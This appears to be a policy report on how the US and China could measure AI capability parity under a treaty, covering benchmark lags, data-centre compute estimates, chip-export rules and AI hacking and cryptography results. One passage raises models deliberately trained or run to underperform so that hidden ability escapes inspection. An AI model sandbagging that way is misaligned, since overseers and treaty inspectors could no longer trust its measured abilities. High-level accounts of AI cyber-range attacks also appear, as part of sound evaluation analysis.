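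Some of CAISI's choices remain open to objection. To make the comparison even, it gave every model the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An equal budget in dollars would have let a cheaper model reason for longer or try more often. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks instead of running them all. Choosing domains and weights in advance prevents an evaluator from picking them to fit the results, but the choices still reflect one institution's opinion of what matters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) criticizes a commercial index and argues against setting weights by hand at all, an argument that applies equally to CAISI.

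British tests of hacking skill make CAISI's verdict more credible. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 70 narrow tests and placed V4 between two American models released five and eight months before it. Jack Clark reports these results in *Import AI 465* and adds that V4 did worse on longer attacks, scoring below a model released seven months before it. UK AISI is not neutral, since Britain is an American ally, but it used its own tests. DeepSeek also admitted to being behind, by its own estimate three to six months. That is longer than the lag of about two months that CAISI inferred from the company's benchmark data.

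### Months behind and distance behind

Epoch AI uses a different version of item response theory, so it doesn't have to fix a weight for each domain. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the available benchmark scores for each model. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, so it has more influence where it is informative. The result still depends on which benchmarks people have built and run. The units are as arbitrary as Arena's, with GPT-5 fixed at 150.

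Epoch AI calculates the lag on a given day by taking that day's best Chinese model and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

The measured lag also depends on how an evaluator treats near-ties. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing China with America, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. Open models lagged by an average of four months if they counted as having caught up when the closed model was not significantly better, and by six months if they had to score strictly higher.

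A lag in months, even if known exactly, does not measure how much stronger the leader is. Over the same five months the open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If the leader speeds up, a rival that stays six months behind will fall further behind in ability. CAISI's figures suggest that if V4 matched the American frontier of eight months earlier, that frontier had since risen by about 460 points on CAISI's scale, roughly doubling its odds of solving a given task every two months.

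Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is an extreme case of a shorter lag accompanying a much larger gap in ability. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On this evidence, Z.ai was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. But American models had improved sharply at hacking in those four months. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The two models were almost equal in mathematics.

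A lag can also be measured backward or forward, as scaling01 points out. The usual, backward measure is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward measure is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The forward lag is a forecast, but it matters more to a government counting on its lead to last, or to one deciding whether to act before a rival pulls further away. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimated an ECI of 155.5 and a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, was at about 161. Moonshot's scores were rising by about 14 points a year, so closing that gap would take around five months. Adding the three months since Mythos Preview's announcement gives a forward lag of more than eight months. Scaling01's trend line for China as a whole gave eleven.

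### Kimi K3 and the summer's tests

Kimi K3 looked like a much stronger case for parity than V4. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or the ability to work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Using an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, scaling01 calculated that K3 lagged by only 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, it lagged by about five months. Clark, who has a stake in the matter as a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks and somewhat weakened its more general ability by doing so.

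A joint British and American team, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), tested K3's hacking ability within a week of its release. One test, ExploitBench, presents 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. K3 completed that step for none of the flaws, while the most capable American models completed it for 20 on average. With partial credit included, K3 scored 32 per cent. Negotiators comparing the models would therefore have to decide whether to count partial progress, which makes K3 look like a weaker version of the American models, or only working attacks, of which it produced none.

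The other test simulated a company network of about 20 computers, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

The team called these results preliminary. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. Zero successes in 41 attempts are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. The simulated network had a planted way in, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms, so reaching step 17 there is little evidence of how a model would perform against a well-guarded network. These limits apply to the American models too, and they are unlikely to account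 for a gap of 20 to zero.

The team also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, the filters that stop the public from using them for attacks. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the same tasks. The weaker Chinese model might therefore be more useful to an ordinary criminal. Unfiltered models are the right ones to test when comparing what two governments could do, but an evaluator needs the developer's help to get them.

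The gap in hacking narrowed over the year. UK AISI put the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Informed estimates still varied considerably after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition, agreed that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months, in remarks published by the state-run China Daily. A lag of four to seven months best fits the broadest measurements of 2026, with a shorter lag for skills that public benchmarks test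 heavily. All of these figures compare released models, and the leading laboratories hold back some of their strongest.

### Benchmarks as a counting rule

If Washington and Beijing wanted to limit or equalise AI capability by treaty, they might be able to measure it by benchmark scores. Outsiders can already test released models, and they can test open-weight models without an inspection visit. Closed American models are harder to test because OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict what a Chinese evaluator could run. Chinese companies could also close their own models if openness became a disadvantage.

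A score also gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. Z.ai's prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics results without changing the model, and giving a model more time to reason can do the same. START I counted a new missile by the most warheads it had carried in any test. A similar rule for AI would count the best score anyone had obtained from a model, but a developer could keep that score down by not trying the best methods. Companies now want high scores, so evaluators mainly have to watch for exaggeration. Under a treaty that capped capability, they would have to watch for models trained to do badly, and satellite photographs could not reveal the hidden ability.

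No benchmark predicts who would win a conflict. The simulated network comes closest, but it has no defenders, and past cyber conflicts suggest that the victim's preparations matter as much as the attacker's skill.

The negotiators of START I could accept crude counts for bombers because bombers would change little in seven years. According to Stanford, some benchmarks that their designers expected to stay difficult for years now become too easy for AI models within months. By the time two governments had agreed on which tests to use and how to weight them, their best models might all score close to 100, and the treaty would record parity even if one country was ahead.

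## Counting chips and data centres

Compute looks better suited than benchmark scores to the role that launchers played in the SALT treaties. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make them, and the largest data centres are easy to see from space.

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, owns the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

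### From cooling towers to chips

Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Satellite photographs show the cooling equipment on the roofs but not what is inside. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units limit how much power the computers below can draw. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye calculated that four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

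They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In some photographs the cooling fans have coloured ghosts, which means the blades were moving. Another shows what looks like water vapour above a tower. This evidence suggests that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data centre directory, also allows for empty racks. About 76 per cent of the racks in the area reportedly hold equipment, which leaves 170 megawatts in use in the three buildings.

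To work out which chips were using this power, Cottier and Bye took estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips go into service four months after they are sold. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, at 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. They then converted the total into H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Their estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

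Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times the estimate for Horinger. Even if the Colossus 2 figure is exact, Horinger could have anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent as much computing capacity. The estimate is precise enough to show which site is bigger, but not to enforce a treaty. If a treaty capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, outsiders could not tell from these photographs whether Huawei was complying.

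Data centres share some of the qualities that made missile silos easy to count. They take a long time to build. At Horinger, it takes about two years to go from starting the shell to full operation. Epoch AI saw only one new building under construction there in August 2026 and expects it to open in early 2028, so a rival would have plenty of warning. A data centre also works just as well after someone has photographed it, unlike an exploit, which becomes less useful once its owner reveals it. An owner could try to mislead a rival watching by satellite, for instance by putting cooling towers on an empty building, but SALT II dealt with a similar problem by banning deliberate concealment.

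### National totals

Estimates for whole countries are rougher. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the technology analyst Dan Wang wrote that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an earlier forecast, used a ratio of five to one and put China's share of the world's advanced compute at 15 per cent.

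China's weaker domestic chipmaking accounts for much of the gap. Huawei's chips perform worse than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of compute is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, which is well below the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

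The shortage will not be easy to fix. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and American export controls restrict China's supply. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei would have about as much memory as Nvidia, but Nvidia would get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

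US export decisions could change the totals faster than new chip factories could. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Counting a country's compute therefore requires tracking chip sales and smuggling, which satellites do little to reveal, as well as construction.

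### Converting one chip into another

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is the most operations per second it can perform on 8-bit numbers, divided by the H100's figure. By this measure, a 910C counts as 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5, so 100,000 B200s equal about 330,000 910Cs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a similar ratio of three to one, and adds that the larger Chinese cluster would use more energy and be harder to coordinate.

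Peak speed doesn't account for a chip's memory or software, which also affect how much useful work it can do. According to IFP, an American think tank, the H100 and the H200 contain the same processor, but the H200 has more and better memory and so runs finished models faster. A treaty that counted peak operations would treat the two as equal. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, which is one reason Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. If the United States and China each had a million H100-equivalents, but American engineers got 40 per cent of the peak speed from theirs and Chinese engineers got 30 per cent, the United States would have a third more usable compute despite the equal count.

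A treaty is still possible. Negotiators accepted cruder rules for bombers, and peak speed, like throw-weight, at least indicates potential. But the parties would have to bargain over the conversion rate and revise it with every new generation of chips.

### Rented chips

Chips are harder to assign to a country than missiles were, because a company can use chips on the other side of the world without owning them. A missile almost always belonged to the country that controlled it, and even in the SALT I dispute over allied submarines, everyone knew who owned the vessels. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, train models on American chips in third countries. If a Chinese company rents 100,000 chips in Malaysia, a count by location assigns them to Malaysia, while a count by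 user assigns them to China. Satellite images of the building would not show who was using the chips.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or several other countries. According to BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions by renting compute in third countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. They must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese firms, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

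The rule comes close to counting chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of what Huawei has at Horinger. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster on paper. A customer could presumably still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Chips scattered this way are poorly suited to training one large model but work well for running many copies of a finished one.

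If enforcement works, Washington will learn far more about how much compute Chinese companies rent. Beijing will not get matching data about American companies, so the arrangement will still fall well short of the exchanges of figures under START I.

Ownership can also confuse the count in the opposite direction. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model to their customers. Much of that work runs on American chips in American-owned data centres. It spreads Chinese models around the world and earns money for the developers of some of them, but it would be odd to count the chips as Chinese compute.

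Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest recording the ambiguity instead of resolving it. They would measure part of a country's AI power in zettaFLOPS and state separately what share the country controls itself. One zettaFLOPS is a thousand billion billion operations per second, and Horinger has about 0.16 zettaFLOPS at 8-bit precision. A country that used one zettaFLOPS and rented 0.4 of it abroad would have a sovereign share of 0.6. That share matters in a crisis because foreign providers can cut off the computing power they rent out.

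### What the chips are doing

A data centre can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The same chips can recommend videos or help plan a military operation. SALT II could exempt tankers that visibly could not serve as bombers, but nothing visible on an AI chip rules out military use. A limit on military compute would therefore have to cover civilian compute as well or rely on inspectors who could see what the chips were running.

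National totals also don't show how widely each country's chips are divided among companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China starts pooling chips in 2026, until a single national project holds 10 per cent of the world's total. That project would match or exceed OpenAI's estimated share without China acquiring more chips. A government could pool chips quickly, and to outsiders it might at first look as if data centres were just changing customers.

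### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If a new training method reaches a given level of ability with half the chips, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. What matters for capability is the product of the two:

effective compute = chips × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the leader has eight times as many chips as the follower, both know the same methods, and algorithmic progress doubles efficiency every eight months. If the follower never adds a chip, its effective compute will be twice today's level after eight months, four times after 16, and eight times after 24, when it matches the leader's present level. The leader's effective compute will also have grown by then, since it benefits from the same progress.

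The eight-month doubling time is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The follower would need 15 months if efficiency doubled every five months, and 36 if it doubled every twelve. Outsiders have trouble measuring the true rate because companies keep many of their best methods secret.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a serious problem for any limit on chips. If two countries froze their chips at parity for seven years, the period START I allowed for its reductions, and efficiency kept doubling every eight months, each would end with about 1,400 times its original effective compute. Parity would survive if both used the same methods. But if one side privately found a method four times as efficient, it would be 16 months ahead with the same number of chips, and satellites could not detect the lead. MIRVs undermined SALT I's launcher limits in a similar way, but the other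 side could detect them by monitoring flight tests.

### A wide gap and a short lag

The United States has seven times as much compute as China but leads by only months, which is puzzling if compute is so important. Wang puts the lead at six to nine months, and the broadest measurements of 2026 suggest four to seven.

The calculation above held the follower's chips fixed, but everyone's compute is growing fast. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the follower's chips grow at either rate while efficiency doubles every eight months, its effective compute doubles about every four months. The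 table shows how long the follower would then take to reach the leader's present level.

| Leader's advantage in chips | Months if the follower's chips stay fixed | Months if they double every nine months | Months if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 times | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 times | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| 25 times | 37 | 20 | 17 |

A sevenfold gap thus becomes a lag of 10 to 12 months. The lag is short mostly because growth is fast, which fits the finding that a lag in months can stay the same while the gap in ability widens. A chip count gives only a rough estimate of a lead. By the same arithmetic, if the count of China's chips is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated lag changes by about four months, which is as long as some estimates of the whole lag.

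The model still predicts a longer lag than evaluators have measured. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only two to four times, so China seems to have more effective compute than the chip count suggests. Rented chips may explain some of this if the national totals leave them out. Distillation, in which a developer sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, may also contribute. The follower then benefits from compute that the leader paid for. If distillation halved the compute that a follower needed, a sevenfold gap would have the effect of a 3.5-fold gap, and the lag would shrink by about four months.

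In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from leading American developers. He adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes much like one of Anthropic's models. This is some evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on data taken from Claude, but text written by Claude is now common on the internet, and a model could pick up some of its habits there without anyone collecting Claude's answers deliberately.

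McGuire also stresses that distillation replaces only part of training. The developer needs its own compute for the rest, and more to serve the finished model. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American companies. McGuire therefore thinks the United States should respond to distillation mainly by cutting off Chinese access to American chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the lag grows that much, it will be good evidence that access to American chips and models had been keeping it short.

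A gap in compute also affects how many AI workers each country can run, which RAND argues people overlook when they fixate on model parity. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times as many chips free to run them, it can put seven times as many copies to work on weapons design, hacking or scientific research. Chip counts are a better guide to how many copies a country can run than to whose best model is more capable.

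Clancy and Naugle try to capture both by listing a country's compute alongside the number of frontier models it has in each generation. They compare this to air power, where a small fleet of the newest fighters would do well against a larger fleet several generations older. They offer the measure only as a sketch and leave more efficient training methods out of their model. On the eight-month assumption, such methods could double the value of a country's whole stock of chips in less time than Huawei takes to finish one building at Horinger.

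## Sudden and undisclosed gains in hacking and code-breaking

A treaty on AI parity, whether it counted chips or benchmark scores, would reflect only what each side could do on the day of the count. In April 2026, the best American model at hacking could sometimes break into a weakly defended practice network. By November, two models could break into a hardened one every time, and two American companies had used unreleased models to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. A measurement of the balance taken that spring would have been badly out of date by December.

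### From a weak network to a hardened one

UK AISI tests hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. A newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the first version's success rate. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That article reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last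 Ones, while gentic.news reports two.

UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research and, unlike earlier ranges, has no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems and received no other instructions (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

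| Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

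GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Under a treaty that counted only passes and failures, the two models would be rated as equal, although the newer one does the same job for about two-fifths of the cost. At the newer model's median cost, a government could run a thousand such attacks for $168,000.

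Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run real network. It had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to the attacks. The testers had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 onwards. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most companies depend on. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. But GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same range, so these conditions cannot explain the improvement between models. UK AISI adds that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could have produced stronger results.

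### Crossing a threshold without a visible event

A rival's seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a data centre looks the same from space before and after its model becomes able to break into hardened networks.

Even the developer may not know exactly when a model makes such a gain. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working exploits. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". After its first tests of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, and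 that trusted testers would be the first to get its strongest hacking abilities.

The jump from no successes on Zero Energy to success every time does not mean that the underlying skill appeared suddenly. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same 226 hacking challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older model solved 34 (15 per cent) and the newer one 86 (38 per cent), which is a large gain but much smaller than the one on Zero Energy.

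One reason for the difference is that a long attack fails if any essential step fails. If an attack has *n* steps and each works with probability *p*, the whole attack works with probability *p*^*n*. With 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 85 per cent of the time will complete the attack less than 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 21 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 74 per cent. Real models can retry a failed step, so their success rate rises less sharply than this, but steady improvement in small skills can still produce a sudden change in what a model can accomplish. A rival that tracked only the small skills might not anticipate that change.

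Steady growth would also use up any margin in a treaty quickly. Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model more than 8 points above the current frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Eight points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the rate that scaling01 estimated for Moonshot's models, it will reach the limit in about seven months:

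8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a measurement error of 2 points would amount to nearly two months of progress. If inspectors needed a new test and took five months to build it, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy, the frontier would rise by about 6 points before they could use it, out of a permitted margin of 8. American and Soviet negotiators took more than four and a half years to turn the Vladivostok terms into SALT II. The frontier would rise by about 64 points in that time, eight times the permitted margin.

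A limit on the lead would last longer than a fixed ceiling if both sides kept improving. If two countries start level and one gains 14 points a year while the other gains 10, the first will be 8 points ahead after two years. If the second instead stops improving at the start, for example because it has lost access to foreign chips, it will be 8 points behind after about seven months.

### Equal on average, far ahead in hacking

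GPT-6 Astra's lead was uneven. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, the model stood out most in hacking, but it came third on an index of coding agents and last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge.

Such jaggedness can make a treaty's measure of parity misleading. Suppose the measure is a model's average score in five fields, each out of 100. Country A's model scores 60 in every field. Country B's scores 50 in four fields and 100 in hacking. Both average 60, so they count as equal under the treaty, although B's model might be able to break into networks that A's cannot defend. A separate limit for each field would address this, but only in the fields that the negotiators included.

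Results also vary from one hacking test to another. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, but 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. If two countries' models both scored 100 per cent on the original test, negotiators could call them equal without knowing which was better at exploiting new flaws.

A model's best performance can also be much better than its reliable performance. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86 correctly every time when testers repeat the questions with slightly different wording. A benchmark with one try per question would give a score of 98 and not show that the model reliably answers only 86.

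In a conflict, the ceiling matters more to an attacker, who can often fail and try again. A model that breaks in once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did on the small British network, has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). A defender has to succeed every time. A system that stops 98 per cent of attacks has only a 67 per cent chance of stopping 20 in a row, and at 86 per cent the chance falls to 5 per cent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, because a failed attack may alert the defender. Even so, two countries with the same ceiling could differ greatly in how well they would defend themselves, so one score would not be enough to compare them.

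### The encryption findings of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so fixing them means switching to different algorithms.

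The two companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to resist quantum computers).

American officials had already confirmed part of this. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately described a "significant threat" and urged the owners of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum algorithms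 faster. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both may be true, since a flaw that takes enormous resources to exploit could threaten military secrets but not ordinary bank accounts.

Britain's NCSC gave a similar account. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

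It is less clear which older algorithms remain safe. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older families of public-key encryption (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. On 3 December, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

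Cryptographers call any attack that works faster than an algorithm's designers intended a weakness, even if it is too slow to use. If an algorithm should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, an attacker whose machine performs a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. A weakness that cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major research result, but the attack would still take about 40,000 years. One that cut it to 2⁸⁰ steps would let the attacker read the message in two weeks. The statements from all three American agencies fit a wide range of possibilities between these last two cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much the balance has changed.

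### What a rival could infer

Before December, China's government had some warning that American models were getting better at cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a single shared key. Neither affected any system in use, so a Chinese analyst could reasonably have concluded that deployed encryption was safe for the moment.

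Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than three months before it published these attacks. An inspector who tested the model in April for hacking but not for cryptography could have recorded its hacking ability accurately and still missed its ability in cryptography. Under a treaty, a government might honestly declare its models' abilities and later turn out to be wrong.

After the December announcements, the same analyst would know that some deployed cryptography has a flaw and that at least two American companies have unreleased models able to find such flaws. The analyst would also know that the US government had learned of the flaw before the announcements, but not how long before. Without the dates, China could not work out how long American intelligence might have been exploiting the flaw, or how quickly the unreleased models were improving.

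The announcement also made the flaw easier to find. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has six algorithms to examine and gives each a 2 per cent chance of having a flaw that it could find. Once it learns that at least one of them does, the chance for each rises to about 18 per cent, so a search that looked like a waste of computing power becomes worthwhile. The NSA's guidance offers further clues. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it tells operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

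American officials have a similar problem, because a Chinese laboratory might have found the same flaw and told nobody. The joint statement itself warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Each government therefore has reason to plan for the worst case, in which the other can already read some of its messages. This could be dangerous in a crisis, particularly if leaders fear that intercepted messages have given away the positions of mobile missiles or submarines. (No public evidence connects the December findings to nuclear command systems.)

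A code-breaking advantage would also expose past messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A government that changes its encryption algorithms cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

Outsiders may learn even less in the future. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for any further work. Soghoian considers a halt unwise and doubts it would succeed. If the research continues in secret, a rival will find it hard to tell whether an American laboratory has stopped looking or has found something and kept it secret.

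### Patches, short leads and averages

The main argument against these concerns is that defenders adapt. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had already issued patches at record rates over the summer, with no comparable rise in attacks by September. Attacks using AI then rose markedly, but the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

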